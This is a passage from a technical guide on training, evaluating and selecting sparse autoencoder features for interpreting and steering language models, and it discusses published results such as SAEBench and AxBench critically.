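| Activations | Residual stream, layer 8 of 12 (768 numbers) |
| Width | 24,576 (expansion factor 32) |
| k | 32 |
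| Training data | 820 million tokens of web text |
| Batch size | 8,192 tokens (100,000 steps) |
| Learning rate | 0.0001; also try 0.00005 and 0.0002 |
| Auxiliary loss | 512 dead latents, weight 1/32 |
| Dead after | 10 million tokens without activating |
| Optional last stage | 25 million tokens with the KL term |

This SAE has about 38 million weights. In 32-bit precision, the weights, their gradients, Adam's two running averages and the averaged copy of the weights take about 0.75 GB. The scores for one batch take 0.8 GB, and their gradients take another 0.8 GB. With GPT-2 small and a buffer of a million shuffled activations, the total comes to roughly 5 GB, which fits on an 8 GB graphics card. Saving all the activations to disk would take about 1.3 TB, so it is easier to compute them during training and discard them after use. The run needs around 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which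 take a few hours on a recent consumer card.

OpenAI's published dictionary with k = 32 gives a rough target for the added loss. Yin and colleagues measured 0.114 at layer 6, and layer 8 should be somewhat higher because the added loss grows with depth. A much larger value points to a mistake in the preprocessing or too high a learning rate. If the run is sound but the error is still too large for the intended use, doubling k is the first thing to try, since it requires almost no extra compute or memory. Widening the dictionary to 131,072 latents would multiply the memory for weights and scores by more than five and the tokens needed for convergence by almost three.

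## Checking whether the learned features can be relied on

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so users have to judge a new dictionary by indirect checks. It makes sense to start with unexplained variance, added loss and the count of dead latents, because these need only a pass over some held-out text. Reading examples takes longer, and comparing seeds or adding a random control means training more SAEs.

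### Reconstruction, added loss and dead latents

The unexplained variance is

FVU = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. A dictionary that always returned the average would score 1. On unscaled activations, the user should leave out the first token of each text, which can hide a poor fit everywhere else.

For the second check, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use a score called loss recovered:

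(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is the loss when reconstructions replace the activations, and H₀ is the loss when the activations are set to zero. Suppose H is 3.0 and H* is 3.2. If zeroing the activations raises the loss to 12, the score is 98%. If zeroing them raises it only to 5, the same reconstructions score 90%. The added loss, H* − H, is 0.2 in both cases, so it is the safer number to report.

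A low added loss means the reconstructions keep most of what later layers need to predict this kind of text. It measures the dictionary as a whole, so many individual latents could still be meaningless.

Counting dead latents accurately takes a lot of text. A latent that activates on one token in a million has a 37% chance of not activating in a million tokens, and a 5% chance of not activating in three million. Even an accurate low count is weak evidence that the features are reliable. In the experiments on Gemma-2-2B described below, only about 1% of latents were dead even in SAEs with random, untrained encoder rows.

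### Why good reconstruction can come from the wrong features

Suppose activations are spread evenly over a plane, and a dictionary has three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°. Every point lies between two neighbouring directions, so two latents with positive values can reconstruct it exactly. Turning all three directions by 60° gives a second dictionary that also reconstructs every point exactly, yet each of its directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the nearest direction in the first. A user therefore can't determine from reconstruction error which set the network built its activations from.

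In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs can recover known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct width and number of active latents, and measured the cosine similarity between each true direction and the nearest decoder direction.

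In the easier version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained around 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a similarity above 0.8 to any decoder direction. Top-K recovered 99.9% of the true directions.

The other version varied the features' frequencies from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000, because real models also seem to have a long tail of rare features. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but Top-K recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, so the low figure does not apply to SAEs in general. These figures come from the current preprint, and the ICML 2026 abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives the same result for "three out of four" architectures.

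Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all activations, so an SAE can miss most features and still explain much of the variance. Top-K found about five times as many correct directions as the other SAEs at the same explained variance, so explained variance is a poor measure of recovery.

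Korznikov and colleagues suggest that Top-K did better because its hard limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. They repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations with correlated and hierarchical features. With k = 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for Top-K, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. The four ranked in the same order by explained variance, so that measure can still help when comparing SAEs trained on the same data. But high explained variance doesn't mean that an SAE has recovered the true features well. With k = 100, BatchTopK explained 89% of the variance with an average similarity of only 0.49.

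### Reading examples at several strengths

The examples that activate a latent most strongly are the easiest to find, but they can make it look more specific than it is. A latent whose top ten examples all come from court rulings may also respond, more weakly, to any formal prose. Those weak activations matter as much as strong ones when someone uses the latent as a detector. Users should therefore read examples from the whole range of activation strengths, and check some randomly chosen latents as well as the ones that looked promising.

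A language model can describe latents and test those descriptions at scale. Korznikov and colleagues picked 200 random latents and had GPT-4o-mini write a short description of each from up to 15 examples that strongly activated it. A second copy of the model then used the description to sort 100 new passages, 50 that activated the latent at various strengths and 50 chosen at random. The score is the share it sorted correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

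This test is fairly lenient. Random passages are mostly about other subjects, so a description such as "legal text" may score well for a latent that responds only to a single phrase in contracts. Passages that resemble the examples but don't activate the latent would make a harder test. A high score suggests that the description roughly predicts when the latent is active. It doesn't show that the latent activates on every passage that fits the description (absorption can leave gaps), or that the network uses the latent.

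### Comparing training seeds

If an SAE finds features that are really there, a second SAE trained from different random starting weights should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Top-K SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, maximizing the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder row and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

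Two SAEs trained from different random seeds shared 42% of their latents on a layer of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents each, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 each. Adding more seeds increased the share of latents with a counterpart only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. The overlap fell as the width or k increased and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than Top-K SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

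This is hard to reconcile with Top-K's lead on artificial data, since two SAEs that had both found the true features would agree. One possible explanation is that real activations are closer to the artificial data with unequal feature frequencies, where even Top-K missed more than half of the features.

Latents without a counterpart were less readable on average, but some had excellent descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. A single training run therefore misses features that a person would recognise, and a readable latent may not appear again in another run.

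In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 Top-K SAEs on GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64, and estimated the probability that each latent reappears in another run. The average was about 0.75. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. The average is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model, layer and width were different, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

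In one test, Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable latents to make up for their lower frequency. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents, which more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

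Individual unstable latents change from run to run, but together they span a similar space each time, much as the two rotated dictionaries above cover the same plane, so they are not simply noise. However, this space had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, so agreement on it is a weak form of recovery.

A user can check whether latents are repeatable by training one or two more SAEs with new seeds and finding the nearest decoder direction for each latent that matters. The runs have to be independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similar latents in neighbouring layers there may partly reflect shared starting weights. A latent that reappears is a repeatable product of the training method, but it can still fail to match the concept it seems to represent. Absorption lowers the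 training loss whatever the seed, so a latent for words starting with "S" might miss "snake" in every run.

### Comparing with a partly random dictionary

High scores mean little without a comparison to dictionaries that have random parts. Korznikov and colleagues trained three of these as controls alongside ordinary SAEs, using the same data and settings. In the first, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns. In the second, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the third, the encoder rows stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

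They compared these on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using 500 million training tokens and dictionaries 32 times as wide as the activations. The table gives results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents on average. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent. Editing is the score on RAVEL, a test that transfers latent values from one subject to another. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

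| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The SAE whose decoder was kept near its starting values scored 0.88 for readability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. The controls also remained competitive with ordinary Top-K. Korznikov and colleagues infer that Top-K's success on artificial data is an artifact of the simple setup. That goes further than the evidence, because scores that can't detect feature recovery can't rule it out either.

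The summary claim that random baselines "match" trained SAEs also needs care, because it uses the best control for each score separately. No single control in the table comes close to the trained SAEs on all three scores. Across all layers and models, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 41 of the 60 comparisons of probing and editing.

The control that did best is also the least random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a learned component of 0.6. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a latent with that learned component can point quite strongly towards a real feature. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves a learned component of about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing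 score to 0.637.

Some of the editing scores are close because the edits had little effect. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, since it preserves everything and changes nothing. On one Llama-3-8B layer where neither SAE edited much, a JumpReLU control that explained none of the variance still scored 0.485, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.527. The random decoder's 0.554 in the table is also close to 0.5.

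The controls are still useful, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs. They advise running all three controls on the scores the user relies on, with several seeds if possible, and comparing the trained SAE with the controls on each score separately. If the trained SAE does clearly better, that is evidence that training found something that random directions or random activation patterns don't provide. If it doesn't, the score can't be used to support a claim about learned features, though the dictionary may still work for its intended purpose.

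### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench scores each SAE in eight ways. Five of the scores cover reconstruction, readability, single-latent probing, absorption and RAVEL editing. A sixth measures how well the SAE can be used to remove a model's knowledge of biology without harming its performance on other subjects. The last two measure how deleting latents affects classifiers. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that conflates profession with gender and deletes the latents for gender. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents for one class and checks whether only that class's classifier loses accuracy.

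Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven kinds, mostly to test whether better reconstruction leads to better results on other measures, and often it didn't. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed best and Top-K came second. Matryoshka SAEs ranked in the lower half for reconstruction, yet between 40 and 200 active latents they did best on absorption, probing, editing, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Wider dictionaries improved reconstruction and readability but made absorption worse for every design except Matryoshka. No single k was best on every measure, but 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise.

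A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), casts doubt on some of these scores. Chanin ran each test five times on one published SAE, changing only the test's random seed, and used the spread in scores to calculate how much two SAEs' scores must differ, with one run each, for the difference to be meaningful.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
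| Probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing, one latent, original 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Readability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the earlier table, the fully trained SAE and the random decoder differed by 0.029 on probing. Single runs of the five-dataset test can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.035, so the two may appear tied partly because the test is not sensitive enough.

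SCR and TPP have a worse problem than noise, because they can give better SAEs lower scores. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as training went on. On artificial data, SCR at its standard setting ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests. Without them, the five scores on which Matryoshka SAEs led are reduced to probing, editing and absorption (which the audit did not cover).

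The 113-dataset version of probing was the most reliable test he examined, but it distinguished poorly between variants of one design. When he compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, a different one came first on many of the other scores for each training seed. SAEBench will probably be of little help in choosing between two similar dictionaries unless the difference in scores is large or holds over several seeds.

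### Methods that may recover more

The single-pass encoder is an obvious possible cause when SAEs miss features. Iterative methods let latents compete to explain the input, which statisticians call explaining away. For example, wet grass could mean rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the grass looks the same.

BeFOND, the iterative method that Vafaii and colleagues published in October 2026, works this way. On SynthSAEBench, they report that it learns more accurate dictionaries and detects rare features better than single-pass SAEs, and that its advantage grows as features overlap more. The gain on rare features matters most here, because Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs missed those features. However, the comparison includes the single-pass SAEs BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU, but not plain Top-K. Plain Top-K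 was the clear winner in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial tests, so it is unclear how much BeFOND would improve on it.

Earlier results with iterative inference were mixed. Vafaii and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who kept an SAE's learned dictionary and replaced only its encoder with an iterative search. The gap in recovery remained, which suggests that the dictionary was the main limit. A better encoder added after training is therefore unlikely to make up for poor decoder directions.

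Another approach trains ordinary Top-K SAEs from several seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions from these runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the directions most likely to reappear. After brief tuning, it explained nearly as much variance as a normal SAE and remained competitive on SAEBench. The method requires several training runs, and it makes the dictionary more repeatable but not necessarily closer to the truth.

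### Useful features and the model's own units

Steering requires less of a latent than explanation does. Suppose that later layers respond to an activation's component along some direction r, and that a decoder direction d has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with r. Adding c·d shifts that component by 0.6c, so making c about 1.7 times larger gives the same shift as steering along r itself. The larger addition also moves the activation further in directions unrelated to the goal, which may or may not cause visible side effects. The editing scores above are consistent with this, since decoder directions held near random values worked as well for editing as fully trained ones.

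A successful edit is therefore good evidence that the edit works on inputs like those tested, but weak evidence that the network itself computes with that latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, one of several that training could have produced.

The number of checks a user needs depends on the claim. Someone who wants to steer the model can test the edit directly on new prompts and treat the latent's description as a hint about where to look. To use a latent as an alarm, a user needs to count the cases it misses. Claiming that the model reasons in terms of a feature requires much more evidence. The latent should reappear across seeds and beat the random controls, and removing its contribution should change the model's behaviour in the predicted way.

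## Choosing the features that matter for a task

A task usually needs between one and a few hundred of a dictionary's latents, and which ones depends on the task. A classifier or an alarm needs latents that are active whenever the concept appears in the input. Steering needs latents that change the output when their values are increased, and these are often different from the ones that detect the concept.

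### Searching by label

The quickest method is to search the automatically generated descriptions of the latents. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, publishes these for many open dictionaries, along with passages that activate each latent. A search takes seconds and needs no data, so it works well for drawing up a shortlist.

Searching latent descriptions is a poor way to make the final choice for steering. A language model writes each description using only passages that activate the latent, so the description covers what activates the latent but not how the latent affects the output. Feature splitting can also produce several narrow matches for one concept, and the search misses any latent whose description is wrong or vague.

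### Comparing activations on two datasets

A user who has examples can compare latents directly. The positive examples have the property of interest, and the negative ones lack it but should otherwise be as similar as possible. The user runs the model on both sets, encodes the activations with the SAE, and averages each latent's value over each set, counting it as zero wherever the latent is inactive. The score of latent i is the difference between the two averages:

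D_i = mean z_i (positive) − mean z_i (negative)

The user then keeps the m latents with the largest differences in either direction. Some methods compare how often a latent is active instead of how strongly, or require a large difference in both. Others use mutual information, which measures how much knowing a latent's value reduces uncertainty about the model's behaviour and can detect nonlinear relationships.

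All these scores pick up accidental differences between the datasets. If the positive examples contain more exclamation marks, latents for exclamation marks will rank high.

Even with good data, the top m latents may not be the best set for steering. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested four of these rules on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. The tasks were changing sentiment, reducing toxicity and handling conflicts between a prompt and the model's own knowledge. As m grew from 100 to 1,500, success usually rose quickly and then levelled off or fell.

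Liu and colleagues also made 32 sets by keeping the top 50 latents and drawing another 50 at random from the next 100. Some of these sets outperformed the original top 100. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best of 32 noisy measurements would beat the average even if all the sets were equally good. The winning sets would need to outperform the top 100 again on new prompts to show that they are better.

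They attribute this to feature splitting, which can leave one fragment of a concept near the top of the ranking and an equally useful fragment far below it. To recover the lower fragment, they add each high-ranking latent's nearest neighbours by decoder direction, giving less strength to less similar neighbours. Adding these neighbours raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons, by a median of about 1.2 percentage points and at most 4.5.

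They also treat similarity to a probe's direction as a sign that a latent will steer well. This sign may be unreliable, because in their own results on Gemma-2-2B, steering along the probe's direction itself raised success on knowledge conflicts only from 41.1% to 42.4%, while steering along the difference in mean activations raised it to 60.3%.

### Correlating latents with outcomes

Many tasks have no natural pair of datasets but do have a score for each answer, such as correct or incorrect. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, rank latents by their Pearson correlation with that score, y:

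r_i = Cov(z_i, y) / √(Var(z_i) · Var(y))

If y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a share p of the answers succeed, this becomes

r_i = D_i · √(p(1 − p)) / s_i

where D_i is the difference in means between successes and failures and s_i is the latent's standard deviation over all answers. Correlation therefore favours a latent that differs consistently over one that merely takes large values.

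Cho and colleagues measure latents on the tokens the model generates, because latents on the prompt mostly reflect how the model processes the question. When an answer has several tokens, they use each latent's highest activation. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) adapts the method to find latents related to calibration, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

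A latent can correlate highly with success without causing it. For example, if easy questions tend to get short answers, a latent for short answers could correlate with correctness, even though raising it would only shorten the answers. One version of CorrSteer therefore tests the candidates by steering with them on validation data and discards those that do not improve the result.

### Why a latent that detects a concept may not produce it

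When steering adds a small multiple c of a latent's decoder direction d_i, the model's score for a next token t changes by approximately

Δℓ_t ≈ c · (∇ℓ_t · d_i)

where ∇ℓ_t is the gradient of that score with respect to the activation. The encoder row, which determines when the latent is active, does not appear in this formula. A latent can be active on every mention of a concept while its decoder direction has almost no effect on the words for that concept. Ordinary SAE training doesn't prevent this, since it rewards only reconstruction.

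Steering with a latent that is active on one word can make the model write a word that would come next, rather than the word itself. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the example of a latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B that is active on the word "primary". Steering with it at moderate strength had no clear effect, but at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing a text that had just mentioned "primary".

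### Scoring the effect on the output

Arad and colleagues measure the two roles separately. They first use the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation to a latent's decoder direction and multiplies the result by the output matrix. This shows which tokens the direction would favour if the remaining layers did nothing. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form a list L for the latent.

The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens, T, that are also in L:

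S_in = |{t ∈ T : t ∈ L}| / |T|

For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the latent by ten times the value of the strongest latent on that prompt. They then find the token in L that the model now ranks highest. If r is its rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary, then

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

S_out = P(with the edit) − P(without it)

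This takes about six seconds per latent on one A40 graphics card. Scoring all 16,384 latents of a small dictionary would take about 27 hours, so it makes sense to start from a shortlist.

Arad and colleagues scored 6,800 latents, 100 chosen at random from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each network, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both, and those that did tended to produce words that accompany the concept, as when a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

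They then steered with each latent on 50 short prompts and counted the words from L in the next 20 tokens. Each text contained 0.5 to 0.6 of these words on average. Dropping latents with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents and raised the average by around 0.4, while dropping the same number at random made no significant difference. However, this test uses the same word list as the output score, so their results should agree to some extent.

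AxBench, a steering benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, is a more independent test. A language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how relevant it is to the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The table shows results for two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
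|---|---|---|
| SAE, AxBench's published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, published result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, published result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that their filtered scores are two to three times AxBench's published ones. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the improvement is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered scores cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all concepts. The filter therefore predicts well which latents will steer, but it doesn't find a better latent for a concept whose latent fails.

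### An invented example

Suppose a user wants a model to write about rain and has as many passages with rain as without. The numbers below are invented. The output score uses the user's own list of rain words instead of each latent's list L, which makes sense whenever the target is known in advance.

| Latent | Active on | Mean, rain | Mean, other | Difference | Standard deviation | Correlation | Output score |
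|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Measurements | 20.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 0.30 | 0.000 |
| B | The word "rain" | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.79 | 0.002 |
| C | Text about to mention rain | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.210 |

Latent A has the largest activation difference because many of the rain passages are weather reports full of measurements. Latent B has the highest correlation and would make the best rain detector, but steering with it might produce "coat" or "drops", the words that follow "rain". Latent C has the smallest difference of the three and is the only one that makes the model write about rain.

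A practical procedure is to shortlist latents by label, difference or correlation, and then rank them by their effect on the output. A shortlist of only one or two latents could have left out C.

### Readability and steering value

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more readable latents are also better for steering. If they were, users could choose a dictionary by its readability score. The team trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, using five designs, including Top-K, at six levels of sparsity. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents.

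Wang and colleagues measured readability with SAEBench's score, using 14 new passages per latent. They measured steering with AxBench's scoring on 100 latents per SAE. They tried six steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and then scored it on five others.

The rank correlation between readability and steering (Kendall's τ_b) was 0.298, so in a random pair of SAEs, the more readable one was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Part of this correlation may come from differences in sparsity. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar numbers of active latents, the average correlation fell to 0.17, with a 95% interval that included zero.

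They then introduced another way to choose latents, called Δ token confidence. Let C be the average of −log p over the q most likely next tokens. The score is the change in C when one latent is multiplied by ten on a neutral prompt:

ΔC = C(with the edit) − C(without it)

They set q to 1, which worked best. If the edit raises the probability of the most likely token from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, ΔC is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. A large positive or negative value means the latent strongly affects the prediction. ΔC doesn't show which words the latent favours, so a user with a particular concept in mind still needs a shortlist of relevant latents.

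| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Δ token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as a 52.52% improvement over the output score. That figure is the difference in percentage points between two average improvements over no selection, 127.63% for Δ token confidence and 75.11% for the output score. Dividing the scores in the table directly gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. The output score did better than Δ token confidence in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design, including Top-K on Gemma-2-2B, where the gap was small (0.310 against 0.301).

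After this selection, the correlation between readability and steering fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first version of the study (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported −0.07 because it compared readability with the percentage gain from selection instead of the final steering score.

Top-K SAEs were an exception, with a correlation of 0.39 before selection and 0.47 after it. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 18 SAEs (the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.80), but it gives users no reason to ignore readability when choosing between Top-K SAEs.

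A latent's readability was a poor predictor of how well it worked for steering. Steering with only the most readable 10% of latents changed the average score by −35% on Gemma-2-2B, +10% on Qwen-2.5-3B and −19% on Gemma-2-9B. For example, one latent for the symbol "pi" had a perfect readability score but a steering score of zero.

Some of the mismatch may come from the scoring. A latent described as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts" scored 0.57 for readability and 1.32 for steering. Almost any text fits that description, so a judge could easily find the concept present. A high steering score is more convincing when the description is specific.

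### Recognising a wrong choice

A badly chosen latent often has no visible effect until the strength is so high that the text breaks down. It may also produce words that follow the concept rather than the concept itself, such as "school" for a latent that represents "primary". Endless repetition of the target word may only mean that the strength is too high. Arad and colleagues saw this with a latent for hair that worked well at a lower strength, so the user should reduce the strength before rejecting the latent.

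If random latents do as well as the selected ones with the same tuning, the selection rule contributed nothing. A latent that is a poor choice for a detector will miss cases or raise false alarms on new text. A low output score is not a reason to reject a latent for this use.

### Holding out data

In a search over thousands of latents, some are likely to correlate with the outcome by chance. With 400 examples, an unrelated latent typically has a correlation of about 0.05 with the outcome, in either direction. Among 16,384 independent unrelated latents, the highest correlation would be around 0.2. Rarely active latents can have even higher correlations by chance, because only a few examples determine them.

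The user divides the examples into three parts, keeping all text from one document or prompt in the same part. The user ranks latents on the first part, chooses the number of latents and the steering strength on the second, and measures the final result to report on the third. Nobody should look at the third part until every choice is final. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels shows how good a result chance alone can produce.

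Trying several sets of latents and reporting the best also inflates the result. If 18 equally good sets have independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best will look about 0.09 better than it is. Wang and colleagues tried several sets for each SAE and kept the best. They describe using separate instructions to choose the strength but not the set, so their scores after selection may be somewhat high. Δ token confidence beat the output score by 0.079 on average.

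When a filter rejects the only latent for a concept, an evaluation should count that concept as a failure, or at least state how many concepts remain. A method that averages 0.5 on the 40% of concepts it keeps and scores 0 on the rest averages 0.2 over all concepts.

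## Steering the text a language model writes

Steering leaves a language model's weights unchanged, so a user can turn it off or apply it only to some requests. An instruction in the prompt has the same advantages, requires fewer resources and usually works better, so it is the natural baseline for steering.

### What clamping does to an activation

Clamping sets latent f to a chosen value α. The full procedure encodes the activation x into latents z and records the reconstruction error e = x − x̂. It then replaces z_f with α, decodes the edited latents z′ and adds the error back:

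x′ = W_dec z′ + b_pre + e

The edited latents differ from the original ones only in latent f, so W_dec z′ = W_dec z + (α − z_f)d_f. The remaining terms, W_dec z + b_pre + e, add up to x by the definition of e. This leaves the formula from the first section:

x′ = x + (α − z_f)d_f

In the worked example from the first section, the activation was (1.4, 0.8), and latent 3 had a value of 1.0 and the direction (0.6, 0.8). Clamping latent 3 to 4.0 adds 3.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) to the activation, which becomes (3.2, 3.2).

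The full procedure gives the same result even when the SAE reconstructs badly. With k = 1, the reconstruction is only (0.6, 0.8), so the error is (0.8, 0). The clamped latent decodes to (2.4, 3.2), and adding the error gives (3.2, 3.2) again.

The example also shows how a large edit causes side effects. Re-encoding (3.2, 3.2) gives scores of 0.8, 1.6 and 4.0 for the three latents. Latent 2 scored 0.1 before the edit and now scores higher than latent 1, so an SAE with k = 2 would keep latent 2 and drop latent 1. Later layers of a language model can have the same problem, because a large edit along one direction also changes every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

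Many methods add a fixed multiple of the decoder direction, c·d_f, instead of clamping. Clamping sets the latent to the same value on every token, while addition applies the same shift to every token. Addition also takes less compute because it needs only the decoder direction. Clamping needs the current value z_f, and a Top-K SAE has to score all its latents to find out whether latent f is among the top k.

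### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

Later layers are a sensible place to start because their latents tend to affect the output more, but no single depth works best in every case. On the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B, researchers have steered successfully at layers 17, 20, 32 and 39. Testing one layer near the middle and another about three-quarters of the way through takes little effort.

The user also has to decide which tokens to edit. Some methods edit every token, including the prompt, and others edit only the tokens the model generates. Editing the prompt can change how the model represents the question, so editing only the generated tokens is safer when the answer must stay on the subject.

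A strength of 100 may be huge for one latent and modest for another, so it helps to express strength relative to the latent's usual values, often as a multiple of the highest value it reaches on ordinary text. The user can then take about 20 prompts unrelated to the concept, try a range of multiples on half of them, and keep the other half for the final measurement. If two strengths score about the same, the lower one is likely to do less harm.

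Over-steering is usually easy to see in the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, publish samples from Gemma-2-9B that show several forms of it:

- With a latent for China, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing.
- With a latent for physical training, it drew a house in text characters and filled it with the word "hypertrophy".
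- With a latent for medals, it multiplied a silver medal by a gold one while working out a restaurant tip.
- With a latent for ornithology, it wrote that Walt Disney began life as a plain-looking bird.

Milder cases are harder to judge. Steered with a latent for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. A language model rated the answer 1.5 out of 2, but someone who wanted a translation would probably find the advice odd.

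### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of making a model write about a given concept. The tests used two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

Each method had to work the concept into answers to ten ordinary instructions. GPT-4o-mini gave every answer the three ratings that the previous section described, for the concept (a), relevance (b) and fluency (c). Written out, their harmonic mean is

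score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means at least 83% of the answers scored zero.

For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best one on five instructions, and reported its score on the other five. The table gives averages over the four layers and how often each method beat the SAE on a concept, counting a tie as half a win.

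| Method | Average score | Wins against the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% |
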